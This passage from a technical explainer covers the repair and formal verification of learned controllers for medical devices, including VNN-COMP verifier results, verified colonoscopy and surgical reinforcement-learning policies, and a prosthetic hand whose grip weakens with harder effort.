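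ReachECO achieves this with a controller that divides the possible states into cells and assigns one action to each. In simulated cruise control, it repaired all five controllers in about 2 seconds each when it was given in advance the states that made a crash unavoidable, and in about 19 seconds when it was not. Given those states, it changed about 8% of the controller's behaviour, whereas fine-tuning the same type of controller changed 97%. The method needs a model that covers everything the system might do, and Kresse and colleagues say the main remaining challenge is scaling it to more variables. An ankle network with forty inputs is a much harder case, partly because no model fully predicts the wearer's next movement.

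*ShardNet* (2026) builds either-or limits into the network, so they hold throughout training and no repair is needed. This extends the layers described in the previous section to limits like the ankle's conditional one, and the paper reports a loss three times lower than that of the repair method used for comparison. The continuity argument still applies, so a ShardNet controller for the ankle would also have to jump across the gap or stay on one side. Outside control, *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (Ma, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) repairs networks that treat similar people differently, and proves that the repair holds for up to 93% of all possible inputs.

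In the studies described here, none of these 2025 and 2026 methods has run on a medical device. Only networks repaired with NNRepLayer and SARP have controlled one, each in tests on a powered ankle worn by one able-bodied person. Recent work on wearable robots still limits the controller's commands instead of relying on repair. In *Recursive Self-Improvement of Exoskeleton Assistance Policies through Human-in-the-Loop Feedback* (2026), an AI agent revises an arm exoskeleton's control program between trials, and separate software limits the torque at every control cycle, whichever version of the program is running.

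## Proving the bound for every input in a region

Repair guarantees the limits only on the samples it used. Verification uses computation to check a whole input region at once. Given a network *f*, a region *R* and limits *l* and *u*, a verifier tries to establish that

$$l \le f(x) \le u \quad \text{for every } x \in R$$

The region is usually a box, which gives each sensor reading a lowest and a highest value. A verifier calculates what the network can output over whole sets of inputs, because a box contains too many to test one by one. Testing even two values for each of the ankle network's forty readings would take 2⁴⁰ runs, about a trillion. The verifier either proves the bound, finds an input that violates it, or runs out of time without an answer.

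### Interval arithmetic on two units

The simplest way to do this is interval arithmetic, which replaces each number in the network with a range and carries the ranges forward layer by layer. To find the highest value of a unit's sum, take the highest value of each input that has a positive weight and the lowest value of each input that has a negative one:

$$\bar s=\sum_i\big[\max(0,w_i)\,\bar x_i+\min(0,w_i)\,\underline x_i\big]+c$$

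The bars mark each input's highest and lowest values, and *c* is the unit's constant. Swapping the two values for each input gives the lowest sum. A ReLU then sets any negative end of the range to zero.

Take a network with two inputs, *a* and *b*, each between −1 and 1:

$$y = 6\,\text{ReLU}(a+b) + 6\,\text{ReLU}(a-b)$$

Suppose the limit is 15. Both sums range from −2 to 2, so both ReLUs output between 0 and 2, and interval arithmetic bounds *y* between 0 and 24. That bound is correct but too loose to prove that *y* stays within the limit, even though the true maximum is 12. It is loose because interval arithmetic adds the two units' maxima, which cannot occur together: the first unit reaches 2 only when *b* is 1, and the second only when *b* is −1.

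Splitting the region reduces this error. If *b* lies between 0 and 1, the first sum is at most 2 and the second at most 1, so the bound is 12 + 6 = 18. The bound for the other half is also 18. Splitting each half again lowers the bound to 9 + 6 = 15 for *b* between 0 and 0.5, and to 12 + 3 = 15 for *b* between 0.5 and 1. The two negative quarters mirror these, so the limit holds in all four quarters and therefore in the whole region.

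For pieces of width *w*, the largest bound is 12 + 6*w*. Proving a limit of 12.1 would take 120 pieces, and a limit of exactly 12 could not be proved with any number of pieces, even though the network meets it.

The network violates a limit of 11 because its output at *a* = *b* = 1 is 12. The bound of 24 does not prove a violation, since the bounding method may overestimate the network's output. Verifiers therefore also run the network on inputs that seem likely to exceed the limit. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it once.

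Majd and colleagues use the same arithmetic to calculate the bounds *L* and *U* for their repair. In the layer being repaired, the inputs for a given sample are fixed and the weights are unknown, so the ranges apply to the weights. If a weight of 0.5 may change by up to 0.1 in either direction and its input is 3, their product lies between 1.2 and 1.8. From the next layer on, the weights are fixed and the calculation is the same as above.

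### Splitting on the units

Splitting input ranges suits networks with few inputs. Halving the range of each of the ankle network's forty readings once would produce about a trillion boxes, so verifiers for networks with many inputs usually split on whether each ReLU is on or off.

The small network has two units, each on or off, so there are four cases. If both are on, *b* cancels and the output is 12*a*, which is at most 12. If only the first is on, the output is 6(*a* + *b*), again at most 12. The case with only the second on works the same way, and with both off the output is 0. The output is therefore at most 12 in every case, a limit that no amount of input splitting could prove.

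A mixed-integer verifier uses a solver to handle these cases. It describes each ReLU with the same four linear conditions and on-off variable that NNRepLayer uses in repair, but the weights are fixed and the inputs are unknown. The solver searches for the largest output in the region. For the ankle network this takes at most 96 on-off variables, one per unit, whereas the repair needed one per unit for every sample. Ninety-six variables still allow about 10²⁹ combinations, so the solver has to rule out most of them in groups.

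Branch-and-bound verifiers do the discarding with a quick bound that is tighter than interval arithmetic. If a unit's sum *s* lies between a negative *L* and a positive *U*, its output never rises above a straight line:

$$\max(0,s)\le \frac{U(s-L)}{U-L}$$

In the example, *L* = −2 and *U* = 2, so each ReLU is at most *s*/2 + 1. Adding the two lines gives *y* ≤ 6*a* + 12, which is at most 18. This bound is as tight as the one from interval arithmetic after one split, because the formula keeps *b* as a variable, so it cancels.

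The verifier first calculates a bound on the output for the whole region. If the bound meets the limit, the proof is done. If not, the verifier picks a unit that could be on or off and calculates a separate bound for each case. It drops every case whose bound meets the limit and keeps splitting the rest. A ReLU network has finitely many on-off patterns, so with enough time and exact arithmetic this process always ends in a proof or a counterexample. Verifiers with this property are called complete.

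The main tools combine these methods. According to its developers' description in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), PyRAT splits inputs on small problems and ReLUs on larger networks. The developers of α,β-CROWN, which won the 2025 competition, say it uses straight-line bounds on a graphics processor and adds a mixed-integer solver for smaller networks.

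### The size of network that verifiers can handle

The competition gives each tool a network, a region, a limit and a deadline. α,β-CROWN won again in 2026, against twelve other tools. These results come from Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, and "decided" means that the best tool found either a proof or a counterexample:

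| Task | Weights and constants | Inputs | Decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control tasks, checked over all states in a bounded space | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | 12 of 12 |
| Collision-avoidance advice for aircraft | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Remaining life of an aircraft part | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | 62 of 62 |
| Recognising small photographs | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| Recognising large photographs | 138 million | about 150,000 | 18 of 18 |

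The aircraft advice networks show how far verification has progressed. When researchers first tried to verify them, some cases took days and some never finished. In 2026, three tools decided all 186 cases with a time limit of about two minutes per case, and the winner took less than three seconds on most of them.

The ankle network has only about 3,500 weights and constants, so its size should not be an obstacle, but its forty inputs are a bigger concern. The closest match in the table is the network for aircraft parts, which also reads a window of recent sensor values. Seven tools decided every case for that network, but in many of those cases only 2 to 16 inputs varied, by 5% to 40%, while the rest stayed fixed. A proof for all walking would have to let all forty inputs vary over wide ranges.

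The size of the region often matters more than the size of the network. In a small region, most units stay on or stay off throughout, and only those that can switch need splitting. This helps explain how a verifier can handle a network with 138 million weights when the region contains only small changes to one photograph. One set of tasks in the 2026 competition tests this effect directly, using networks rewritten to compute the same function with more units that can switch. The two best tools still decided all 120 cases, while the next two decided 108.

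To build another set of tasks, the organisers ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 questions about image networks trained to be easy to verify. It failed to decide 2,994 of them within 1,000 seconds each. An undecided question isn't evidence that the network breaks the limit, but an engineer can't use it as proof that the network stays within it.

For the control tasks in the first row, the verifier proves more than a bound on a command. Each network includes the controller and a model of the system it controls. The verifier checks that every state the network marks as safe meets the safety condition and leads only to other states marked as safe. Such a proof supports the claim that the device moves within limits, provided the model is right. That assumption is reasonable for a system with two to six variables and known equations of motion, but not for one that includes a wearer.

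### Whether to trust the verifier

A verifier is a program and can have bugs. Ladner and colleagues count each tool's wrong answers, including violations reported without a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN had one, the fourth-placed tool had 94, and five of the thirteen tools had none. One of those five, Vibecheck, came second overall, and its developers built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

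A false alarm takes up some of an engineer's time, but a false proof could put an unsafe controller on a device. A sound verifier never gives a false proof, but errors in a tool's code can make it unsound even if the mathematics behind it is sound. One entrant, SobolBox, samples the region, searches near the extremes and reports a limit as met if it finds no violation. Its developer describes this method as high-confidence but unsound.

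An engineer can reduce this risk by running two independently written verifiers. A stronger check would be to have the verifier output its proof in a form that a much simpler program can confirm, which the organisers name as a long-term goal for the competition. Even a correct proof usually assumes exact arithmetic, whereas the processor on the device rounds its results.

### Repairing until the verifier finds nothing

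Verification can find violations of the bound that remain after repair. In the loop that Majd and colleagues propose, each violation becomes a sample for the next repair, and the process repeats until the verifier finds none.

In the first section, repairing the one-input network at a shin angle of 30° left an output of 45.2° at 60°, above the limit of 24°. If the region runs from 0° to 60°, the verifier returns 60° as a counterexample, and a second repair covers both 30° and 60°. The output now rises to 11.9° at a shin angle of 10° and then more slowly to exactly 24° at 60°. It never exceeds the limit, so the verifier confirms the whole region and the loop ends.

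Majd and colleagues prove that if the loop ends and the verifier is sound, the repaired network meets the limit everywhere in the region. The theorem applies only if the loop ends because the verifier proved there were no violations, not because it ran out of time without finding one.

The loop is not guaranteed to end. Changing the weights to fix one set of samples can create a violation elsewhere, and fixing that can create another. Each new sample also makes the repair problem harder to solve, adding up to 32 on-off variables when the third hidden layer is being repaired. At some point the solver may find no weights that satisfy every condition. As written, the published algorithm also replaces the old samples with the new ones after each round, so a later repair could undo an earlier one. Keeping every counterexample would prevent this but make the repair problem larger.

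Majd and colleagues tried the loop on the ankle's fixed range with a published mixed-integer verifier. They checked a set of chosen samples rather than one large region, and counted a sample as robust if no change of up to a given radius in each input could push the command out of range. At a radius of 0.5, all the samples were robust after one round of repair. At a radius of 1, 88% were robust after the second round and 100% after the third.

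The proof behind the last figure covers only a small box around each chosen sample, not the space between the boxes. If each of the forty readings could span 40 units, a box of radius 1 would fill about one part in 10⁵² of the region. But readings from normal walking also occupy a tiny part of the region, so the boxes may still cover much of an ordinary gait. How much they cover depends on the scale of the inputs, and Majd and colleagues do not give a unit for the radius. If the radius is one degree, a strap that slips by five degrees moves the readings outside every box.

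### Choosing a colonoscopy controller by proof

Clipping keeps the ankle angle within a fixed range, so that bound does not need verification. Two simulated surgical studies from the University of Verona and its partners apply verification to controllers that choose between movements, because these controllers have no single number to clip to a range.

The later of the two, *Constrained Reinforcement Learning and Formal Verification for Safe Colonoscopy Navigation* (Corsi, Marzari and colleagues, 2023), uses a network to steer the tip of a simulated endoscope, a capsule 36 mm long with a camera, through a soft virtual colon. The software divides each camera image into a four-by-four grid and gives the network the average brightness of each square as a number between 0 and 1. The network picks one of five actions: turn up, down, left or right, or go straight on. The open channel ahead looks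 dark and a nearby wall reflects the light, so turning towards a bright edge of the image risks driving the tip into the wall.

Corsi and colleagues turned this into four properties, one for each edge. If the squares along the top edge have brightness between 0.8 and 1 and the others lie between 0 and 0.6, the network must not choose "up". The other three edges have matching rules. The network outputs a score for each action and picks the action with the highest score, so the verifier has to compare the outputs with each other and show that the forbidden action never scores highest anywhere in the region.

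They trained 5,000 policies from different random starting weights on the hardest of four colon models. They then kept the best 300, judged by how often a policy reached the end of the colon and how rarely it hit the wall. They compared ordinary reinforcement learning with a constrained version, which also counts the time steps spent touching the wall and tries to keep the total below a threshold. The table gives the number of policies, out of 300 for each method, that broke each property:

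| Forbidden action | Ordinary training | Constrained training |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 300 | 221 |
| Down | 246 | 198 |
| Left | 80 | 53 |
| Right | 167 | 161 |
| No violation of any property | 0 policies | 3 policies |

Both methods reached the end of every colon model in every trial, so the navigation tests did not reveal that each of the 300 ordinarily trained policies would turn up towards a bright wall for at least one image. Corsi and colleagues suggest that such images were rare in training. One policy, for example, acted safely on one image and dangerously on another that differed by 0.18 in a single square.

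Choosing a policy by proof also avoids the selection bias that comes from choosing by test score. Suppose 300 policies each fail in 1% of runs, and an engineer tests each one 100 times. Each has a 37% chance of passing every test, so about 110 will look perfect. The more candidates the engineer tries, the more the best score overstates reliability, and only fresh tests can correct it. But if the verifier is sound, a policy that passes verification meets the four properties no matter how many others failed.

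The protection depends on the verifier being right. If a bug made it wrongly pass one faulty policy in 1,000, checking 300 faulty policies would give a 26% chance of at least one false pass, and the engineer would select the policy that passed. Running a second verifier on the selected policies is therefore worthwhile.

Corsi and colleagues call the three surviving policies completely safe, but the proof only rules out four turns in four kinds of image. It does not limit how hard the tip presses on the wall, and the constrained training that produced the policies tolerates some contact. The rules are also simple enough that a filter could enforce them on any policy by removing the forbidden action and taking the highest-scoring one left. The study did not compare its method with such a filter, so it does not show what selecting policies by proof adds. One likely benefit is that a filter would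 never need to change the actions of a policy that already obeys the rules.

### Measuring how much of a region is unsafe

*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Formal Verification for Tissue Retraction* (Pore, Corsi and colleagues, 2021), an earlier study by the same group, deals with networks that fail the proof, which is the usual outcome. In the study, a simulated surgical arm grasps the fat over a kidney and lifts it to expose a tumour. The network's eight inputs describe the gripper, the positions of the tip and the target, and the distance between them. The network moves the tip half a millimetre at a time in each direction, or holds it still. Eleven properties describe the edges of a safe workspace in the approach and lifting phases.

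Interval arithmetic can fail to show that one action always scores higher than another, because it bounds each score separately. Suppose that for an input *x* between 0 and 4, the safe action scores *x* + 1 and the unsafe one scores *x*. The safe action always scores 1 higher, but the two ranges, 1 to 5 and 0 to 4, overlap, so comparing them can't show this. Dividing the region into five equal pieces solves the problem, because within each piece the unsafe score varies by only 0.8 and stays below the lowest safe score.

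Pore and colleagues' tool keeps dividing the region until it can classify each piece as safe or unsafe. It reports whether the property holds and also the violation rate, the share of the region's volume in which the network breaks the property. They compared two policies, one trained with a penalty for leaving the workspace or touching an organ and one trained without it.

| | With penalty | Without penalty |
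|---|---|---|
| Side towards the spinal column, approach | 24.4% | 91.4% |
| Lower limit on depth (z), approach | 9.4% | 61.5% |
| Highest rate among the other nine properties | 0% | 75.0% |
| Average over all eleven | 3.07% | 27.02% |

The penalty clearly helped and barely affected the task, since the average exposure of the tumour was 0.41 with it and 0.42 without. However, the most serious result is not visible in the average violation rate. The trained policy met nine properties throughout their regions but failed one in almost a quarter of its region, on the side where the instrument could strike the spine. Two of the eleven properties had a violation rate of zero for every policy in the study, including the one trained without penalties, so counting them lowers every policy's average.

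Training on only some of the limits could increase violations of the others. One policy, penalised only for breaking the first three limits of the approach, had violation rates of zero on all three but broke the upper limit on depth in 100% of its region. Halfway through training, the policy trained with every penalty had an average violation rate of 39%, which was higher than that of the finished policy trained without penalties.

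### Why a share of volume is not a probability

Pore and colleagues describe the violation rate as an upper bound on the probability of breaking a property. That holds only under an assumption about how often each input occurs. If *V* is the unsafe part of the region *R*, and *p* is the probability density of the inputs that the device meets in use, then

$$\text{violation rate}=\frac{\text{vol}(V)}{\text{vol}(R)},\qquad P(\text{violation})=\int_V p(x)\,dx$$

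The unsafe fraction of a region's volume equals the probability of an unsafe output if inputs are spread evenly over the region, but real inputs are far from evenly spread. If the unsafe part fills 1% of the volume but the instrument spends 20% of its time there, the probability is 20%. If no part of the region is more than *c* times as likely as it would be with evenly spread inputs, the probability is at most *c* times the unsafe fraction. With an unsafe fraction of 3% and *c* = 10, it is at most 30%. Showing that a value of *c* holds for a real device would require a great deal of data from actual use.

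The violation rate also depends on where the designer sets the region's boundaries. Doubling the region's volume by adding inputs for which the network stays within the bound halves the rate, although the network's commands stay the same.

The true frequency could also be far below the rate, and in this study it probably was. Pore and colleagues ran the penalised policy for 1,000 episodes and found that it rarely entered the states the tool had marked as unsafe. They compared the visited states with the unsafe ones on only two of the inputs, with others held fixed or drawn at random. The comparison is reassuring about normal operation in the simulator, but a different anatomy or an unusual starting position could send the instrument to other states.

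Some of the marked states may be impossible. The two positions determine the distance to the target, but a box lets the distance vary independently, so the region includes inputs whose distance contradicts the positions. In normal runs, distance and height rose and fell together along a line, but most violations combined a low height with a large distance.

### Choosing the input region

The same problem affects the ankle. In a real stride, the change in angle between consecutive readings has to match the speed. A box doesn't enforce this, so it includes inputs in which the thigh moves from 0° to 60° and back within 20 milliseconds. The verifier may then report a counterexample that no leg could produce, or take far longer because it has to rule out such inputs.

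The designer can add conditions that tie the readings together, such as

$$|\theta_t-\theta_{t-1}-0.01\,\dot\theta_t|\le\varepsilon$$

where 0.01 is the time step in seconds and ε allows for noise. The standard file format for verification questions could not express conditions of this kind until 2026, when version 2.0 added them, along with questions that involve several runs of the same network. The second addition helps with limits on change, since a designer can now ask whether two successive commands ever differ by more than 2°. The cost is that a failing sensor can produce exactly the contradictory readings that the conditions exclude.

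A proof covers only the inputs in its region, and it is easy to leave gaps. The colonoscopy properties do not cover squares with brightness between 0.6 and 0.8, so a wall at 0.7 falls outside all of them. So does an image that is bright all over, as when the tip faces the wall directly. If each edge consists of four squares, the four regions together make up about 14 millionths of all possible images by volume. The designers picked these regions because they are dangerous, so their small share matters less than the gaps beside them.

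A wearable device's inputs are most likely to leave the region because of a loose sensor or a stumble. A region set by the lowest and highest values in recordings of steady walking will include neither. Widening the region could cover them, but the wider region may contain inputs for which the output exceeds its limit. The one-input network met its limit of 24° for shin angles up to 60°, but at 90° it would output 31.3°, so a proof for the range from 0° to 90° fails. Another repair would fix this but raise the error at 5°, an ordinary walking angle, from 3.4° to 3.7°. In a real network, more units can also switch within a wider region, and the verifier may run out of time.

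The widest useful region is the full range of values that the sensors can report. A proof over that range would cover slipped straps and stumbles, because the software can't receive a valid reading outside it. The control tasks in the competition, which have at most six inputs, come close to this. For a network with forty inputs, the designer may have to settle for a smaller region and have the device check each set of readings against it, which takes two comparisons per reading. When a reading falls outside the region, the software can switch to a simple fallback controller. That controller needs its own assurance, and during a stumble it would take over just as the wearer is trying to recover.

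## A case where clipping cannot help: the hand that opens when the wearer grips harder

A command can stay within its range and still be the opposite of what the wearer wants. *Improving Reliability of Myocontrol Using Formal Verification* (Guidotti, Leofante and colleagues, 2019) examines a prosthetic hand controller that can loosen the hand's grip when the wearer squeezes harder. Its commands run from 0 (open) to 1 (closed), and the software clips them to that range. Suppose the wearer is holding a jug and tenses the forearm to steady it. A command of 0.3 would make the hand drop the jug, but clipping would not change it because 0.3 is a normal command for a partly closed hand.

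Changing the clip doesn't help. Raising its lower bound to 1 would keep the hand closed permanently, and limiting the change per step would delay a deliberate release as much as an accidental one. The limit on the command has to depend on what the wearer is trying to do.

### Why more effort can produce less grip

Eight sensors around the forearm pick up the electrical activity of the muscles. To calibrate the hand, the wearer rests and then makes each movement in turn, and the software labels the recordings 0 or 1 for each motor, with no intermediate levels. Gigli, Gijsberts and Castellini (2020), in *The Merits of Dynamic Data Acquisition for Realistic Myocontrol*, left these out because people follow a changing target with a delay, and because a simple procedure suits amputees better. The software has no recordings of stronger efforts either, because Guidotti and colleagues wanted to avoid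 the muscle strain, fatigue and frustration that repeated hard squeezing can cause.

The model is not a deep network. It is ridge regression, a linear fit with a penalty on large weights, applied to a set of random cosines:

$$f(x)=\sum_i w_i\,\sqrt{2}\,\cos(\Omega_i\cdot x+\beta_i)$$

Here *x* is the list of eight muscle signals. The software draws the numbers Ω and β at random once and keeps them fixed, so training only sets the weights *w*. With enough cosines (Gigli and colleagues used 300), the model behaves much like a sum of bell-shaped curves centred on the recordings. Such a sum gives sensible values for signals between rest and a full grasp, but tends to fall towards zero outside that range.

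A toy version has one recording at rest and one of a grasp. Let *t* be the effort, with 0 at rest and 1 at the calibration effort. For bells of one particular width, the fit is

$$f(t)=-0.138\,e^{-2t^2}+1.019\,e^{-2(t-1)^2}$$

This gives 0 at rest, 0.53 at half effort and 1 at the calibration effort. It gives 0.62 at 1.5 times the calibration effort and 0.14 at twice that effort. In an example that Guidotti and colleagues plot, the predicted grip also falls, reaching zero at about twice the calibration effort.

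### A property that relates grip to effort

To state what the hand should do, Guidotti and colleagues draw a straight line from the average signals at rest, *r*, to the average signals for an action, *a*. They assume that as a person pushes harder, the muscles keep roughly the same proportions, so the signals move further along this line:

$$x(t)=r+t\,(a-r)$$

The property is then

$$f(x(t))\ge 1\quad\text{for every } t\ge 1$$

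In words, any effort at or above the calibration level must close the hand fully. The sensors' range sets the largest *t* that needs checking.

The property does not cover release, so a hand that never opened would satisfy it. Only the recordings at rest, which are still included in the fit, push the command back to 0 when the wearer relaxes. Failure to release is also a problem. In *Learning and Online Replication of Grasp Forces from Electromyography Signals* (2025), participants controlled the force of a prosthetic finger through a neural network. They could bring the grip to zero only by relaxing their forearms completely, which they found hard.

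### Searching with a tolerance

To prove the property, a program must show that no effort satisfies both *t* ≥ 1 and *f*(*x*(*t*)) < 1. Guidotti and colleagues used a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, which decides whether any values satisfy a set of logical and arithmetic conditions at once.

An SMT solver first treats each inequality as a yes-or-no statement. For example, the conditions might be *x* ≥ *y*, either *y* > 0 or *x* > 0, and *y* ≤ 0. The last condition rules out *y* > 0, so the solver has to choose *x* > 0. It then checks the arithmetic and finds a solution such as *x* = 1 and *y* = 0. If the arithmetic fails, the solver tries another combination of yes and no.

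Cosines make this much harder, because no algorithm can settle every such question when the formulas contain sines or cosines. Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012), in *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals*, showed that the problem becomes solvable if every variable has a bounded range and the solver may use a small tolerance δ. The solver then returns either that the original conditions have no solution or that they have one after each condition is loosened by up to δ. dReal, the solver in the hand study, works this way.

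The tolerance δ can make the solver report a violation that does not exist, but it cannot make the solver prove a false property. Suppose δ is 0.001 and the lowest predicted grip anywhere on the line is 1.0004. The property holds, but the solver may still report a violation because 1.0004 is less than 1 + δ, or 1.001. The software would then repair the model unnecessarily. Guidotti and colleagues say their guarantee holds within the approximation set by δ, but by Gao and colleagues' definition the answer "no solution" is exact. According to *Descriptive Control Theory* (2014), dReal can also write out a logical proof for a separate program to check.

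### Repairing the model with invented data

When the solver finds a counterexample, the software generates a cluster of synthetic recordings around that point, with the same spread as the real ones, so the wearer does not have to squeeze any harder to provide them. For each motor that the action uses, the label lies on a straight line through rest and calibration, so a point at twice the calibration effort gets a label of about 2. The other motors get 0. The software then refits the model to the real and synthetic data together and searches again.

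In the toy version, suppose the sensors can register up to three times the calibration effort, and the solver first returns an effort of 2. After the refit it finds another violation at 3:

| Effort | Original model | After adding a point at 2 | After also adding a point at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 0.62 | 1.61 | 1.44 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.26 | 3 |

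The first refit only moves the fault to efforts above about 2.6. The second removes it from the whole range, and clipping reduces every command above 1 to 1, which closes the hand. The repair also lowers the command at half effort from 0.53 to 0.44, so the wearer has to squeeze slightly harder to half-close the hand.

Refitting for one action can change the predictions for another, so the guarantee holds only if every action passes a final round of checks with the same weights. The published pseudocode keeps only the result for the last action checked, so a program that follows it literally could stop without rechecking an earlier action, although the text describes continuing until no violations remain.

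### A grid search that proves nothing

Guidotti and colleagues compared the solver with a much simpler search. The search calculates the predicted grip at efforts spaced 0.001 apart, from the calibration level up to the sensors' limit, and checks whether any value is below 1. It proves nothing about the efforts between those points.

Still, a violation between two points can't be deep, because the model is smooth. Its slope along the line is never steeper than

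$$L=\sqrt{2}\,\sum_i |w_i\,\Omega_i\cdot(a-r)|$$

and no effort is more than 0.0005 from a tested one, so the grip can't drop more than 0.0005*L* below a tested value. If *L* were 10, the deepest hidden dip would be 0.005, or half a percent of full grip. An engineer could even turn the grid search into a proof by requiring at least 1 + 0.0005*L* at every point, leaving aside rounding errors. Guidotti and colleagues did not do this, but it shows how little room the grid leaves for error when the search runs along a single line.

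### Two experiments with a virtual hand

Eighteen able-bodied people tested the original model and both repaired versions, six in the first experiment and twelve in the second. Each wore the eight-sensor bracelet and controlled an on-screen hand to match a target posture. The actions were rest, a power grasp, and bending the wrist in either direction. To succeed at a task, a person had to stay within 15% of the target for 1.5 seconds, and had 15 seconds to do so. Each person did 36 tasks in random order, and the screen did not show how hard they were squeezing compared with calibration.

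The first experiment used the models as they were. People succeeded in 79% of tasks with the solver's version, and the success rates of the three versions did not differ significantly, but the repaired models kept the predicted activation above the required level more of the time.

The second experiment induced the fault by multiplying the predicted activation by 0.75 in software. Someone who made the same effort as during calibration saw the hand only three-quarters closed, so they squeezed harder.

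| Second experiment | Original | Solver repair | Grid-search repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 14.58% | 46.53% | 45.83% |
| Share of time at the required activation | 12.8% | 46.8% | 42.6% |
| Time on target in failed tasks | 0.45 s | 2.13 s | 2.30 s |
| Average repair time | None | 16.7 s | 14.1 s |

Both repairs roughly tripled the success rate, a statistically significant improvement. If each person did 12 of the 36 tasks with each version, the unrepaired controller succeeded in 21 of 144 attempts, the repair with a proof in 67, and the repair without one in 66.

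With twelve people, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference between the repairs. Treating the two sets of scores as independent gives a 95% range for the difference of roughly −17 to +18 percentage points. But there is little reason to expect a difference, since both methods repair the same fault with the same kind of invented data. The solver's version had no measurable benefit for users over the grid search, but it has the advantage of giving engineers assurance.

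The proved property may not explain the improvement. It guarantees a prediction of at least 1, which the software displayed as 0.75. If the 15% tolerance applies to full activation, success required a displayed value of at least 0.85, which corresponds to a prediction of about 1.13. Training on the invented data, whose labels keep rising above 1, could produce such predictions, but the property did not require them. This gap may also partly explain why people still failed more than half the tasks.

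Participants in both experiments controlled a picture and held no real object, so the study did not measure drops. The conventional prosthesis in *EMG feedback improves grasping of compliant objects using a myoelectric prosthesis* keeps its grip when the muscles relax, and the wearer opens it with a different muscle, so a falling grip command alone would not open such a hand. Other evidence suggests that the fault does not always interfere with use. Gigli and colleagues had 14 able-bodied people wear two real prosthetic hands driven by the same type of model, and all 14 completed a series of household tasks without any such repair.

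### Signals that leave the line

The proof covers one line for each action in a space of eight signals. Guidotti and colleagues acknowledge that fatigue or extreme bending of the wrist would move the signals off these lines. They expect the model's predictions to change little close to a line because the model is smooth, but they did not calculate how far from the line this holds.

Muscle signals can change a lot in everyday use. *Current Trends and Confounding Factors in Myoelectric Control* (Campbell, Phinyomark and Scheme, 2020) describes how they change with arm position, effort, time and electrode shift. Across six sets of recordings from able-bodied people, software that recognises hand movements performed 13% worse when arm position varied and 20% worse when effort varied.

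Evidence on the straight line is mixed. *Force-Invariant Improved Feature Extraction Method for Upper-Limb Prostheses of Transradial Amputees* (Islam, Ahmad and colleagues, 2021) analysed recordings from nine people with forearm amputations. In one example, the pattern across the sensors barely changed as the force increased, which is consistent with the straight line. But recognition was worse at forces missing from the training data, and the researchers suspect that amputees' muscle patterns are not consistent across forces.

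An engineer could instead ask for a proof over a tube around the line, allowing each signal to deviate by a set amount. A grid search can't check the tube, since even 100 values for each of eight signals would make 10¹⁶ points. The solver might be able to, but Guidotti and colleagues expect it to slow down dramatically on harder problems, so it might not finish either.

### Other ways to make grip follow effort

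The same group soon tried to repair the weights directly, without refitting, in *Repairing Learned Controllers with Convex Optimization* (Guidotti, Leofante and colleagues, 2019). For any given input the cosines are fixed numbers, so the output is linear in the weights. A linear program can therefore search for a small change in the weights that makes the output 0 at rest, about 1 at the calibration effort and at least 1 at every known violation, while trying to keep the error on a sample of the training data low.

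With 300 cosines and every tenth training recording in the program, repair took about three minutes and raised the average squared error from 0.0005 to 0.0012. With every fiftieth recording, it took less than two minutes but raised the error to 0.0157. The tests used recordings from 18 people, none of whom tried the repaired controllers. The safety check again covered only a grid of points, so the method does not prove that the property holds between them, although the paper refers to a mathematical guarantee.

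A network can also be designed to be monotone, so that its output never falls when an input rises. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025), a medical statistics paper, does this by squaring every weight so that none is negative. The method does not transfer directly to a hand with eight sensors, because some of them pick up the muscles that open the hand, and a stronger signal from those sensors should loosen the grip.

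A simpler design keeps the strength of a movement out of the network altogether. In Hariri, Englehart and Scheme (2026), in *Is User Calibration Still Necessary for Continuous Myoelectric Control?*, a network chooses which of five gestures the person is making, and a separate formula sets the speed from the total muscle signal *m*:

$$s=\min\!\left(1,\ \max\!\left(0,\ \frac{m-\theta_{lo}}{\theta_{hi}-\theta_{lo}}\right)\right)$$

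The two thresholds are 10% and 70% of the way up the range of signals recorded for that gesture. If the recordings ran from 10 to 60 units, movement would start at 15 and reach full speed at 45, and a signal of 100 would still give full speed. As long as the chosen gesture stays the same, more effort can never reduce the speed, whatever the network's weights.

The remaining risk is that the network picks a different gesture as effort rises. If it mistook a hard squeeze for an attempt to open the hand, the formula would open the hand at full speed. The 16 able-bodied participants moved a cursor instead of a hand, so the study does not show how often this error would make a wearer drop an object. Costanzi, Dimo and colleagues (2026), in *Myoelectric Control for Upper-Limb Exoskeletons*, recommend treating the step from decoded intention to assistance as a separate part of the controller, but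 find no established methods for designing and tuning it.

Tests with amputees have mostly dealt with unreliable control by retraining. *Simultaneous assessment and training of an upper-limb amputee* (Nowak, Bongers and colleagues, 2023) followed one man with a forearm amputation through 31 sessions over 13 months. He used a real multi-fingered prosthetic hand with the same kind of cosine model. When an action became unreliable, he held it for a few seconds in the posture where it had failed, and the software added the new recording to its data and updated the model. By the end he could reliably use four actions, but an earlier attempt to add a precision grip had failed because the model confused it with the power grasp.

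Those updates used strong but comfortable force, so they included no examples of much harder squeezing. The two amputees in *MyoGestic* likewise recorded only the end state of each movement. Neither study describes a check like the one in the Guidotti study. A system like Nowak and colleagues' would need to repeat such a check after every update, because each update produces a new model. Each of the original repairs took about 15 seconds, so either might be quick enough to repeat that often.

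## Testing the bounded controller on the device and with people

A proof about a learned controller concerns a set of equations, but a wearer depends on one particular program, running on one processor and driving a motor that a human body pushes against. Engineers can test these parts roughly in order of the risk to people:

| Test | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Running code | The device's processor computes the expected commands on time | How the joint moves |
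| Bench | The joint follows its commands under loads the engineer applies | How a person loads it |
| Simulation | Behaviour over many strides, and in faults too dangerous to try on people | Anything missing from the model |
| Supervised human trial | How real wearers respond, including to deliberate faults | Rare events, and what happens without a harness |
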